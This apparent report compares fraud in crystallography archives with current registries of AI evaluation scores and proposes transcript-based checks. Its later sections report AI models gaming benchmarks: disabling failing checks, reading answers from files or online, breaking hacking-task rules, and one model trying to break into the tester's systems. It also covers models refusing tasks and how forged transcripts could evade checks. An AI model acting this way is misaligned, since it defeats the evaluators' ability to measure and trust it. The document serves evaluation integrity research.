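In 2006, three groups published structures of the immune protein C3b in the same issue of *Nature*. They worked at Utrecht University, the biotechnology company Genentech and the University of Alabama at Birmingham. The Alabama structure, entry 2HR0, differed from the other two in the shape and position of two parts of the molecule.

The Utrecht group soon noticed that the molecules in 2HR0 formed layers separated by empty gaps 30 to 40 Å thick. This was odder still, because contacts between neighboring molecules hold a crystal together. Piet Gros, who led the group, told Grant (*Crystallographer faked data*) that he had asked the Alabama crystallographer about the gaps and got no satisfactory explanation. According to Retraction Watch, the group then enlisted the well-known crystallographers Randy Read, later the first author of the PDB task force's recommendations,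 and Axel Brünger, who had introduced R-free.

The group first checked whether 2HR0's published statistics, atomic model and structure factors agreed with one another, and they did. But the data showed no signal from the water that should have filled the gaps in the crystal. Long stretches of the protein chain that stuck out into those gaps were also about as sharp as the parts packed inside, whereas exposed stretches normally move more and look blurred. The group published these findings in August 2007 and called for the original detector images.

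The Alabama researchers stood by their structure, replying that fragments of another protein, probably a contaminant, bridged the gaps, and that the usual ways of estimating the water signal were contentious. Nobody could settle the dispute from the deposited files alone, because it was about whether those files came from an experiment.

The university could ask for the laboratory's records, and it appointed a committee of independent protein scientists, who found no raw data, processing output or other experimental records to support 2HR0. In December 2009 the university announced that it wanted 12 PDB entries and 10 papers retracted. The crystallographer denied misconduct. His first papers in the series dated from 1999, and the investigation began only after he published a structure that two other groups had also solved.

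Dauter and Baker (2010), in *Black sheep among the flock of protein structures*, point out that half of the structures came without structure factors, in violation of the journals' and funders' rules, so nobody could have run a consistency check on them. The PDB has required structure factors since 2008, but that rule would not have stopped the other half, which came with them. In April 2018 the Office of Research Integrity, which oversees federally funded health research in the United States, concluded on the balance of probabilities that the researcher who deposited the structures had falsified or fabricated the atomic models in all 12 entries, and the structure factors as well in six of them. The government barred him from federal contracts and grants for ten years.

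### How an entry leaves the archive

After the university's announcement, the wwPDB removed one of the 12 entries in December 2009 and three in February 2010. It removed 2HR0 in January 2016 and the other seven in May 2018, more than eight years after the university asked for their removal.

Requests to remove an entry normally come from its authors, often because they have a better version. A journal's editors can also request removal after they retract the paper. But when a third party such as an employer asks, the wwPDB requires either a retraction of the main paper describing the structure or a formal published report from a government or supranational agency. The university had neither for most of the entries. *Nature* did not retract the C3b paper until 2016, when two of its authors opposed the retraction and a third did not respond. The federal finding came only after the crystallographer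 had contested the charges before an administrative judge.

In an earlier statement, the wwPDB explained that the policy protects due process for the depositor as well as the integrity of the archive. The wwPDB can't search a laboratory or question its staff, and it would be a poor judge of disputes between rivals, so it has good reason to leave findings of fraud to others. But the policy also meant that for years the archive kept distributing structures that the depositor's own employer considered fabricated.

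Removal can be quick when the authors cooperate, as with 3K78. Proteopedia's *Retractions and Fraud* describes an honest case from 2007, in which a research group admitted major errors as soon as they were discovered and withdrew five entries. The errors were caused partly by faulty software. Some depositors to a registry of AI results will not cooperate, so the registry could put a visible warning on a disputed result while someone investigates.

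### Real measurements for invented compounds

A third fraud involved small molecules, whose structures go into the Cambridge Structural Database. The data were real but belonged to other compounds. In an *Editorial* for the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, Harrison, Simpson and Weil (2010) announced the retraction of 70 papers, most from 2007. Two lecturers at Jinggangshan University in China had led the work, one on 41 papers and the other on 29. The university dismissed both within ten days of the announcement, according to *Chinese scientists dismissed after 70 suspect papers* (2010).

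The forgers started with real measurements, usually of a compound that someone else had already described. They replaced one or more atoms in the model and published the result as a new compound. They might change copper to zinc, nickel or iron, or replace an oxygen-hydrogen group in an organic molecule with a fluorine atom. To hide the copying, they often changed the dimensions of the crystal's repeating unit by up to 4% and deleted some of the measurements. One set of data produced 18 supposedly original structures.

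The swaps worked because X-rays scatter from electrons, and neighboring metals have nearly the same number of them (copper has 29, zinc 30). The false structures fitted the data somewhat worse than the real ones had, but not by enough to worry the referees. The referees also missed that many of the false structures were chemically implausible or even impossible.

Ton Spek of Utrecht University discovered the fraud while testing the journal's checking software on back issues. Some structures failed a test of whether two bonded atoms vibrate by about the same amount along their bond, as they should. If the model contains the wrong element, the fitting program compensates for the missing or extra electrons by changing how much that atom appears to vibrate, so the two atoms' vibrations no longer match. Some distances between the metals and the atoms around them were also unusual. A colleague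 then used a program that compares two files of structure factors and found that the same data had been used for supposedly different compounds.

That comparison turned a set of odd results into evidence of fraud. The journal's editors had already rejected many similar submissions, but they had attributed each one to incompetence or an honest mistake, and would often have been right. The following year, the journal retracted 11 more papers by other authors, and its managing editor said in Retraction Watch's *Crystal myth* that the errors in them were probably unintended.

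The fraud surprised people who had trusted the journals' checks. Larsen, the president of the International Union of Crystallography, recalled in her *Letter from the President* that the field had regarded thorough checking as a protection against fraud. Better software has not ended the problem. *The four Rs and crystal structure analysis* (Helliwell and Massera, 2022) cites a preliminary report on a paper mill, a business that produces fake research papers. The mill had allegedly produced nearly 800 papers on invented porous materials, and many of their structures had reached the Cambridge Structural Database.

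### What the present checks would flag

All three frauds came to light before the wwPDB began issuing validation reports in 2013. The reports would have shown some of the clues, though not always in a way that suggested fraud.

| Clue | Fraud | What the present PDB report would show |
|---|---|---|
| Side chains that do not fit the map | 3K78 | Probably RSRZ outliers, which honest structures have too |
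| A bond 15.6 standard deviations from its expected length | 3K78 | An outlier, as the PDB's older checks already showed |
| A near-perfect fit after refitting | 3K78 | Nothing, because the software recalculates R without refitting the model |
| No signal from water | 3K78 and 2HR0 | Two numbers in a table of statistics, outside the headline scores |
| Measurement errors that are too small | 3K78 | A very high signal-to-noise value, which looks like excellent data |
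| Wide gaps between layers of molecules | 2HR0 | No score for this feature |
| The same measurements behind several structures | *Acta E* papers | Nothing, because the report does not compare structure factors between entries |

A referee who read such a report on 3K78 would probably have taken the structure for a mediocre one and asked for corrections. The wwPDB could add the missing tests with little effort. PDB_REDO already refits structures automatically, and Rupp's plot shows that the water test works across the archive. Software could also compare every new set of structure factors with the old ones.

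These additions would catch careless forgers, but a careful one could calculate data from a model that includes water, add realistic errors and copy the usual pattern of uncertainties. The wwPDB's anonymous test server would let the forger check the result before depositing it. Rupp and the Utrecht group succeeded partly because the forgers had overlooked some physics, and nobody knows how many other forgers avoided such mistakes. *Distortions, deviations and alternative facts* (Clegg, 2021) calls crystallography partly self-checking because each structure requires so much data and the data have to obey known laws. An AI model's written answers obey few such laws, so a forged transcript may contain fewer mistakes of this kind.

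### The case for raw images

Neither forger in the two protein cases had collected any detector images. Weiss, Einspahr and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Another case of fraud in structural biology* that if the PDB had required the images, both would have had to forge those as well or give up.

Raw images are much harder to invent than structure factors. Structure factors are a list of numbers that standard software can calculate from any atomic model in moments. Images also record the background scatter from air and water, the characteristics of the particular detector and the slow damage that X-rays do to the crystal. A forger would have to get all of these right in every image. Archived images also help honest researchers, because later software can extract better measurements from them.

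The usual objection is the size of the raw data, since one structure can involve gigabytes of images. Storing them for every entry looked expensive in 2012, but storage has since become much cheaper. Helliwell and Massera report that the union's journals now require papers on new biological structures to cite a permanent identifier for the raw data, and that the PDB's Japanese partner runs an archive for such images. The PDB still has no such rule, so whether researchers face the requirement depends on where they publish.

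A reader of Retraction Watch raised another objection, predicting that people would write programs to fake the images. That is possible, and genuine images can also be mislabeled. Real images of a copper compound would support a false claim about zinc almost as well as the processed data did. Images make forgery more laborious, but the depositor still supplies them.

Records kept by someone other than the researchers would be better evidence of where data came from. Many crystallographers take their crystals to a synchrotron, a large shared X-ray source, which records who used which instrument and when. Those records could confirm that a measurement took place. No such records would have existed for 3K78, because its entry described data collected on a laboratory's own X-ray machine.

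Someone can tamper with an electron microscopy map too. In 2024 *Science Advances* retracted a paper on BRCA1, a protein linked to breast cancer. According to Retraction Watch's *Penn State prof earns second retraction, faces third following university probe* (2024), the notice cited unresolved concerns about the data, including apparent alterations to the maps. An investigator with the original microscope images could rebuild a map and compare it with the deposited one.

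## What today's registries of AI evaluation results check

Crystallographers exposed these frauds by studying data that anyone could download. Someone who doubts an AI score usually has less evidence to examine, because most published scores come without transcripts. In February 2026, two projects began collecting scores in public registries. *Every Eval Ever*, run by a research community called the EvalEval Coalition, gathers results from any source into one format. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, runs Community Evals, which puts scores on each model's page. Both projects check the form of a submission, but neither recalculates the score from transcripts.

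### Every Eval Ever

By May 2026, *Every Eval Ever* held about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. As Batzner and colleagues describe it, each record covers one run and has five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who produced the result, and whether the contributor ran the test or copied the score from a paper or leaderboard. The contributor also fills in the first-party or third-party label here.
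- **Model:** its name and developer, and whether the tester used an online service or a local copy.
- **Settings:** choices such as the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the model's answers.
- **Results:** the score and how to read it, including whether higher is better.
- **Transcripts:** an optional second file with each prompt, answer and mark, plus the tool calls if the model is an agent.

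Suppose a developer submits its model's score of 97% on the test with the coffee mugs. The developer has to name the model, the benchmark and the harness, but can leave out the temperature and the transcripts. An automatic validator checks the format, confirms that all the files are there and warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission and adds it to the registry.

Accepted records are permanent. If the developer finds a typing error, it submits a new record, and the old one stays with a link to the replacement. A retracted record also stays, with a flag and a short reason. When two parties disagree about a result, the maintainers can mark it as disputed, but they do not decide which of two sound runs is correct. Readers can see a dispute without waiting for a verdict, and reaching one took more than eight years in the Alabama case. Nobody had disputed a contribution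 when Batzner and colleagues wrote, so the procedure was still untested.

When contributors do include transcripts, other people can find mistakes that the validator misses. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers with official records from HELM, a testing system developed at Stanford. On one reasoning test, the official record for Pythia-6.9B contained only empty answers, all marked zero. The model had responded, but each response began with a new line, which the harness treated as the signal to stop. On another benchmark, the official run and the rerun each had 1,000 questions with the same ID numbers but shared no questions, because a software library had changed the order of the list that HELM sampled from.

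Converting records into the common format can introduce errors too. If a file from one widely used harness has no numerical score for an answer, the converter enters a zero and labels the answer incorrect.

*Item by item, toward the open science of AI evaluation* describes OpenEval, a smaller registry in which each entry is a single test question, stored with the models' answers and marks. The registry holds more than 225,000 questions and 8 million answers from 64 benchmarks. Storing the answers makes it closer to an archive of structure factors, but its validator also checks only that the required fields are present and correctly formatted. Submissions then get a brief review.

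### What the badges on Hugging Face certify

Hugging Face stores a score in a file attached to the model and displays the score on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. As of December 2026, its documentation page *Evaluation Results* requires only the benchmark, the task and the score in this file. The date, notes on the setup and a link to the source are optional.

Anyone can submit a score for any model by proposing a change to the model's files. The site then shows badges next to the score.

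| Badge | When the site shows it | What a reader still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | A valid cryptographic token shows that the test ran on Hugging Face's computing service with a harness called Inspect AI | Whether the depositor ran the test several times, or whether the model had seen the questions |
| Community | Someone has proposed the score, and the proposal is still open | Whether the score is right |
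| Source | The file links to logs or another outside source | Whether that source supports the score |
| Leaderboard | The score links to the benchmark's page | Anything about how the run went |

Only the verified badge depends on where the test ran. It is a simple provenance check that the test used a computing service, usually one owned by neither the model's developer nor the tester.

The EvalEval Coalition's own site uses "verified" in another sense, to confirm who submitted the results. According to the coalition's *Get a verified checkmark*, an organization earns the mark by submitting results through its official Hugging Face account. A developer that submitted a false score from its own account would therefore get the checkmark too.

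Model owners also have considerable control over what appears on their pages. Suppose an outside tester repeats the coffee-mug test, gets 79% instead of the developer's 97%, and submits the result. The new score appears as a community result while the proposal is open, but if the developer disputes the score, the developer can remove it from the page by closing the proposal. The documentation gives no criteria for when closing a proposal is justified.

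Someone has to remove spam and careless tests, and a model's owner has the knowledge and motive to do it. But the owner also has an interest in how the model scores. In the PDB, a laboratory can't remove another group's structure for disagreeing with its own. InfoQ (2026) reported that Hugging Face keeps a history of changes to evaluation files, but few visitors to a model's page will look through it.

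The people who maintain a benchmark can also hide a model from their leaderboard if they dispute its results. Doing so also removes the model's results for that benchmark from public view on the model's page. This lets maintainers act against a developer's inflated score, but a company that maintains a benchmark and builds models can use the same power against a rival.

The two registries can also check each other to a limited extent. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that copies results from one to the other for four benchmarks. Before submitting a score, the tool looks for existing ones and flags any that differ. This could catch a 79 mistyped as 97, if the correct score was already there.

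### An audit of the public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how well the public record documents its scores. Its system takes results from *Every Eval Ever*, matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and shows readers which information is missing. In June 2026 it covered 101,955 results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, grouped into 50,461 entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a way of scoring.

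They first looked for basic settings that a tester would need to repeat the run. For most tests, these were only the temperature and the maximum length of an answer. For agents, they also looked for the plan and limits of the evaluation. At least one setting was missing from 96.5% of entries. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%, and every entry for an agent lacked the plan and the limits. Even the remaining 3.5% may not be repeatable, because a tester would also need details such as the exact prompt and the model version.

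The audit then counted how many parties had reported results for each pair of a model and a benchmark. Of the 49,865 pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so for those pairs nobody could catch a false score by comparing it with another party's in the registry.

That single party is usually not the developer. By November 2026, 92% of the entries were third-party, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*. Some of these may actually be developers' own scores, because researchers often copy a developer's score into their comparison tables, and someone who collects results from papers could then record it as a third-party result.

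Both the developer and a third party reported results for 180 pairs. The third parties' rows contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' rows contained none.

### How often reports disagree

Ghosh and colleagues flagged a disagreement when two scores differed by more than 5% of the scale, which is more than 5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They give two figures for disagreement between parties, which measure different things.

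About 900 model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party, and in 7.2% of these, at least one measure showed a disagreement. The audit could compare scores from different organizations on the same measure in 181 cases, and the scores disagreed in 94 of them (51.9%).

The 181 comparisons cover at most 181 of the roughly 900 pairs, so the audit apparently had no scores to compare for most pairs. Those pairs count as having no disagreement in the 7.2% figure. The 51.9% figure therefore better reflects how often comparable scores disagree, but it comes from a small group that may not be typical of the registry.

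A disagreement does not mean that anyone misreported a score. The threshold does not account for chance, and the 23 runs of one unchanged setup on LiveMCPBench differed by up to 19 points. Different settings can also change a score by more than 5%.

Some of the disagreements may come from the audit itself. In samples of 200 names of each kind, its software correctly identified 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of scoring measures. If it treats two benchmarks as one, it can report a conflict between scores that aren't comparable. In one of the paper's examples, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on a test called MMLU-Pro, while another organization, Arcadia Impact, reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of different sizes, so the two organizations may have tested different ones.

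### Why the settings are missing

The audit measured what reached the registry. Settings can get lost on the way there, so a missing setting does not show that the developer hid it.

Much of the registry consists of copied scores. In May 2026, 71% of all runs in *Every Eval Ever* came from alphaXiv, a website built around research papers, although the share in the audited part may have been different. A program that collects scores can miss the settings if it reads only a paper's main table and the temperature is in an appendix, or if a leaderboard describes its setup on a page the program never visits. The harness's log is more likely to contain the settings, and the converters can copy them automatically.

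This could explain part of the gap between developers and third parties. If the developers' scores came mostly from announcements and some of the third parties' scores came from logs, the third parties' rows would contain more settings even if both groups had been equally open. To find out, someone would have to look for the settings in the original documents for those 180 pairs.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That is reasonable for anyone who relies on such a platform, since a setting reported only in an appendix doesn't help someone reading the record. But a gap in the record does not show that the developer never published the setting.

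The June check also looked for settings that some tests don't use. In some multiple-choice tests, the model writes nothing and the harness compares the model's probabilities for the possible answers, so temperature and maximum length don't matter.

The EvalEval Coalition has since changed the check. Its *How the four signals are computed* lists eight items, including the harness and its version, the part of the test used and the number of attempts. The check now skips items that do not apply and accepts any of several settings as evidence of how the model generated its answers. In November 2026, 78% of 134,652 entries lacked at least one item. Because both the check and the collection had changed, the fall from 96.5% does not show that reporting improved.

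### Comparison with the PDB

The following table compares the two larger registries with the PDB's rules for a crystal structure.

| | PDB | Every Eval Ever | Community Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Atomic model required | Score required | Score required |
| Evidence behind it | Structure factors required | Transcripts optional | Link to logs optional |
| Description of the method | Detailed description required | Harness required, most settings optional | Notes optional |
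| Person or group responsible | Head of the research group must be a contact | Contributor says who ran the test | Submitter's account |
| Recalculation | R and R-free for every entry | None | None |
| Human review | A biocurator examines the structure and questions the depositor | A maintainer reviews the submission | The model's owner can accept or close a proposed score |
| Minimum quality | None | None | None |
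| Disputed results | Removal normally needs the authors' request, a retraction or an official finding | The record stays, with a flag | The model's owner can close a proposal, and the benchmark's maintainers can hide the model |

The biggest difference is that an AI developer can deposit a score in either of the two AI registries without transcripts, which leaves no evidence for a consistency check.

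None of the three sets a minimum for quality, but the PDB does more to help readers judge an entry, because its percentiles show whether a structure is better or worse than others. *Evaluation Cards* doesn't give entries letter grades, pass or fail them, or rank them by completeness. Ghosh and colleagues want to make reporting choices visible without enforcing a standard.

They worry that developers would present a high completeness score as proof of a good test, when a developer could fill in every field for a test whose questions were in the training data. A pass mark would make readers more likely to mistake completeness for quality. It would also give developers a score to aim for, much as some crystallographers tidy up a validation report without making the structure more accurate.

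Many readers, however, need a simple answer. In the researchers' interviews, everyone who worked on policy asked for clear takeaways because they had little time for technical details. If the registry offers none, they may just use the headline score. *Evaluation Cards* provides a plain-language summary, where a reader might learn that nobody documented how the tester prompted the model. A completeness percentile would also be useful, provided the page made clear that it measured the documentation and not the quality of the test.

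### Coverage against strictness

All these registries have to choose between collecting many results and demanding good evidence for each one. *Every Eval Ever* chose to collect many results. If it had required the basic settings in the June audit, only 1,763 of the 50,461 entries would have qualified.

There are good reasons for this choice. Many contributors are copying someone else's result and have no way to find the missing settings. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the tests in the collection they had would cost up to about $370,000, not including the extra cost of tests on agents. Ghosh and colleagues add that evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand. An incomplete record can still be useful, for instance when it shows that two organizations got very different scores for the same model.

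The project's members also hope that developers will report more once the gaps in their reporting are visible. In *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, an article from project partner IBM Research, Jan Batzner predicts that reporting practices will shift once the community sets a new standard. Some developers may well respond to an empty field next to their name, but a developer has little reason to be embarrassed by a field that nearly everyone leaves empty.

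The PDB's history suggests that encouragement may not be enough. Half of the Alabama structures were deposited without structure factors, despite the rules of journals and funders. In 2008 the archive began requiring this data for new deposits, but it kept its older entries.

*Every Eval Ever* could do something similar, because its records already separate copied scores from results that contributors produced themselves. It could keep accepting copied scores with missing details but require transcripts from anyone who ran the test. Those contributors can usually save transcripts, although they would need a way to keep private test questions from becoming public.

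A developer that did not want to share its transcripts could get around the rule, though, by publishing the score in a blog post and then submitting it as a copied result. The registry could refuse copied scores from the model's own developer, but it would then lose some first-party results. It could also accept those scores and clearly label them as having no evidence attached, which would preserve its coverage but put less pressure on the developer to share its transcripts.

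## Checking an AI score against its transcripts

If a registry did require transcripts, it could check a score much as the PDB checks a structure. Suppose a developer claims that its new model passed 390 of the 500 programming tasks in a test, a score of 78%. The table lists five checks the registry could make, each slower and more expensive than the one before.

| Check | What the developer must deposit | What it can catch | What defeats it |
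|---|---|---|---|
| Count the items | An ID and the exact text of every item | Missing, repeated or swapped items | A made-up transcript for a missing item |
| Recompute the score | The mark for every item and the rule for averaging | Typing errors and wrong averages | Marks changed before the deposit |
| Regrade the answers | Every answer, the grader and the answer key | Changed marks and grading bugs | Answers changed to match the marks |
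| Read the transcripts | Every instruction, message and tool call | Cheating, broken tasks and refusals | Rare cheating, memorized answers and convincing forgeries |
| Rerun a sample | The harness, the settings and access to the model | Altered and forged transcripts | Chance variation, or a model that has changed |

The later checks need a very full record. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) says an agent's record should include everything the agent received, including its tools and any limits on time or cost. The record should also include each step the agent took, with the model's reasoning and the tools' output, as well as the submitted answer and the grader's input, rules and decision. Even the starting instructions can be hard to reconstruct, because they come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the company that runs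 the model.

### Counting the items and recomputing the score

A developer can easily raise a model's score by leaving out failed tasks. If the model passed 375 of the 500 tasks, its score is 75%. If the developer drops 20 of the failures, perhaps because those runs timed out, the score becomes 375 out of 480, or 78%. A registry with the official task list would notice the missing tasks at once. It could then count them as failures and show both percentages.

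Omitting tasks is not always suspicious. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results in 2025 for 498 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. The two missing tasks could change a model's score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The HELM runs had the same IDs but different questions, so matching ID numbers is not enough. Batzner and colleagues found that mismatch by comparing fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the text of each question. On a private test, however, the developer supplies both the list of questions and the answers, so the registry can only confirm that the two agree.

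Recomputing the score is the closest match to the PDB's recalculation of R. It catches typing errors, such as 79 entered as 97, and averages that weren't calculated the way the report states. Batzner and colleagues give an example with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). One script gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 on a standard text, and another gives it 8.79. Both scripts start from the same total error, but the first divides it by the number of tokens, the pieces of words that models process, and the second by the number of whole words.

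### Grading the answers again

Regrading with the developer's own grader tests the developer's report. If the file marks an answer of 3 as correct but the answer key has 4, either the grader has a bug or somebody changed the mark. A better grader can be used to test the benchmark itself, and several benchmarks have done badly on this test.

In SWE-bench Verified, the model writes a patch, a change to the software's code, and the harness runs tests that the model has not seen. Some tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the patch has not broken anything else. If the tests are weak, bad patches can pass. *UTBoost* (2025) added more tests and corrected the program that reads their output. It found 169 patches that SWE-bench Verified had wrongly passed, and 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard changed.

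In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote tests for parts of the code that the old tests never reached. They then generated plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about one in five of the previously passing patches from the top 30 agents. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Stricter tests can also reject good patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests required details specific to one solution. The final count of 2,184 rejections among 11,041 patches still depends on the revised tests being correct.

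The original tests have the same fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests require a function called get_annotation, but that name does not appear in the task description, so a programmer who fixed the bug and chose another name would fail. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI picked tasks that its model struggled with, but the about 82 faulty tasks it found alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

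OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models had reached 80.3%, so they must have been passing some of the broken tasks, which was possible because some tasks had tests that were too lax.

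OpenAI is an interested party, since tests that reject correct answers make its own models look worse. But it also reported the lax tests, which make its models look better.

None of these faults makes a developer's report false, so the registry could keep the official score and add a second one as better graders appear, as the PDB does with its yearly reports. It would not need to run the model again, because it would already have the model's answers.

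Other grading errors come from whoever runs the test. Kirgis and colleagues cite a bug that made Claude Sonnet 4.5's score 16% too low on a test run by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. On CORE-Bench, a test in which agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, a grader that allowed too little numerical error lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 17%. A registry could catch bugs like these by regrading with its own copy of the grader.

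When the grader is an AI model, regrading the same answer may give a different mark. The developer would have to deposit the grader's instructions and exact version, and the registry would have to grade each answer several times to see how much the marks vary.

### Reading for cheating and broken tasks

A correct answer does not show how the model got it. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 had to run three programs from a published study and report the labels on the final graph. It found the labels in the code that draws the graph and never ran the programs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of many tasks where the answer could be found in the files.

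Models also look for answers online. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, tested nine models on nine agent benchmarks in 21,730 runs. In eight cases on a web research test, an agent found the official answer in the published dataset or in a paper. From the transcripts, the researchers also found that the scaffold supplied with a customer service benchmark gave the agent worked examples, some of which were real test items. They noticed this only after paying for the runs, and they threw those results out.

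Successful cheating of this kind seems to be rare on some tests. CAISI searched its old transcripts and had people confirm each case. On the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 solved two by looking up a newer version of the software, in which someone had already fixed the bug. Another model, o4-mini, passed five with tricks such as disabling the check that was failing. Five tasks add only one percentage point to a score. Someone who read 50 randomly chosen o4-mini transcripts would miss all five about 59% of the time.

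Models try to cheat much more often than they succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with rules about which systems they may attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model it checked broke the rules in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one task that AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's own systems.

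Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable, because the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has published.

Transcripts can also show that a score is too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from AISI, covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking tasks. One model refused to take part in about 30% of its attempts. It usually typed its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, so the grader counted these refusals as wrong answers. A registry that read these transcripts would know that the score was a poor measure of what the model could do.

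Broken tasks lower scores as well. Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent deals with simulated airline customers. In some, the official answer broke the airline policy that the agent had to follow. On average, agents solved 20.8% of all the tasks five times out of five, and 40.0% once the faulty tasks were removed. The agents had passed almost none of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the average. The finding therefore depends on whether the tasks really were faulty. AI models flagged them, and the researchers then checked each one by hand.

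### How many transcripts to read

Kapoor and colleagues' transcripts come to more than 2.5 billion tokens, too many for a registry to read by hand. It could instead read a random sample, look for warning signs, or do both. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs that ended in an error or nearly ran out of steps, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

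Mohl and colleagues calculated how many randomly sampled transcripts need to be checked. They assumed that a person notices 80% of problems. If 5% of the transcripts have a problem, the person will notice one in 4% of them, and the chance of reading 75 transcripts without noticing any is 0.96^75, or about 5%. So finding no problems in 75 transcripts is reasonable evidence that the rate is below 5%. An AI scanner that detects only half the problems has to check about 120 transcripts to provide the same evidence. On the 500-task test, a rate just under 5% could still add nearly five points to the developer's score.

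The scanners that Mohl and colleagues built varied greatly in the share of problems they found. One that used GPT-5.4 to look for tasks a model could pass by guessing found 93% of the cases that people confirmed. Another that used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for broken tools found 17%. The people could see the scanners' output while they worked, so these figures may be too high. Scanners also raised many false alarms, often because they lacked information about what the task was meant to allow. CAISI got better results when it gave its AI reviewers the intended solution.

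Some problems leave no clear trace in a transcript. In a hacking task, Claude Opus 4.6 used a secret key without looking it up, apparently because it had seen the key in training. The human grader was unsure whether that counted as cheating, and both scanners' results were inconclusive. Reading the model's reasoning might settle such cases, but some developers don't show it to outsiders. AISI, for example, did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

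### Running some of the tasks again

A developer who alters a transcript carefully can get it past every check described so far. The registry can test whether the transcript is genuine only by using the model itself.

Suppose that the model really passed 375 tasks, and that the developer altered the transcripts of 15 failures to reach 390. After the deposit, the registry picks *m* of the 500 tasks at random and runs the model on them. Assume for now that it recognizes any altered transcript whose task it reruns. The chance that it misses all 15 is

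C(485, m) / C(500, m)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. The top line counts the samples that contain only untouched transcripts, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. For 50 tasks the answer is about 20%, and for 100 tasks it is about 3%.

A developer who wants a high score would turn failures into passes, not the reverse, so the registry could improve its odds by sampling only from the 390 tasks marked as passed. The chance of missing all 15 altered transcripts then falls to about 12% with a sample of 50 tasks and 1% with 100. On a test of dangerous abilities, where the developer may want a low score, the registry would sample from the failures instead. Small frauds remain hard to catch, though they also change the score less. If the developer altered only three transcripts, adding 0.6 points, a random sample of 100 from all 500 would miss all three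 about half the time.

Real reruns give less clear results, because a model may pass a task on one try and fail it on the next. If the registry recognized only half of the altered transcripts it reran, a sample of 100 would miss all of them about 20% of the time, the same as a sample of 50 with perfect recognition. The registry could run a disputed task 20 more times. A model that normally passes half the time would almost never fail all 20, but one that passes 5% of the time would do so in about 36% of cases. The developer could then say, perhaps truthfully, that its model's original pass was lucky.

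### A claim of 78% and a rerun at 74%

The registry could instead run a whole test and compare the totals. If it gets 74% and the claim was 78%, how much it can conclude about the claim depends on which tasks it used.

If it used 500 fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty, each score has its own sampling error. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.78 × 0.22/500 + 0.74 × 0.26/500) ≈ 0.027

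and the gap of 0.04 is about 1.5 times as large. Even if the model was equally good both times, chance would produce a gap at least this wide about 14% of the time. That is weak evidence against the developer. It does not confirm the claim either, because a comparison of this size would detect a true gap of four points only about a third of the time, at the usual 5% threshold.

If the registry used the same 500 tasks, it could compare the runs task by task.

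| | Passed in the rerun | Failed in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in the claimed run | 350 | 40 |
| Failed in the claimed run | 20 | 90 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the 60 tasks on which the runs disagree. If nothing but luck separated the runs, about half of the 60 should favor each one. The test statistic is

z = (40 − 20) / √(40 + 20) ≈ 2.6

and luck would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. The gap is still four points, but it is much stronger evidence here because both runs faced the same easy and hard tasks.

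So something other than luck probably differed between the runs, but the test can't show what. The developer may have altered transcripts or submitted the best of several runs. It may also have used a different harness, or the model may have changed since. Close agreement wouldn't prove that the model has the ability either, because a model that memorized the answers in training will pass the same tasks again. Fresh tasks that are no harder than the old ones could expose the memorization.

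### Why honest runs differ

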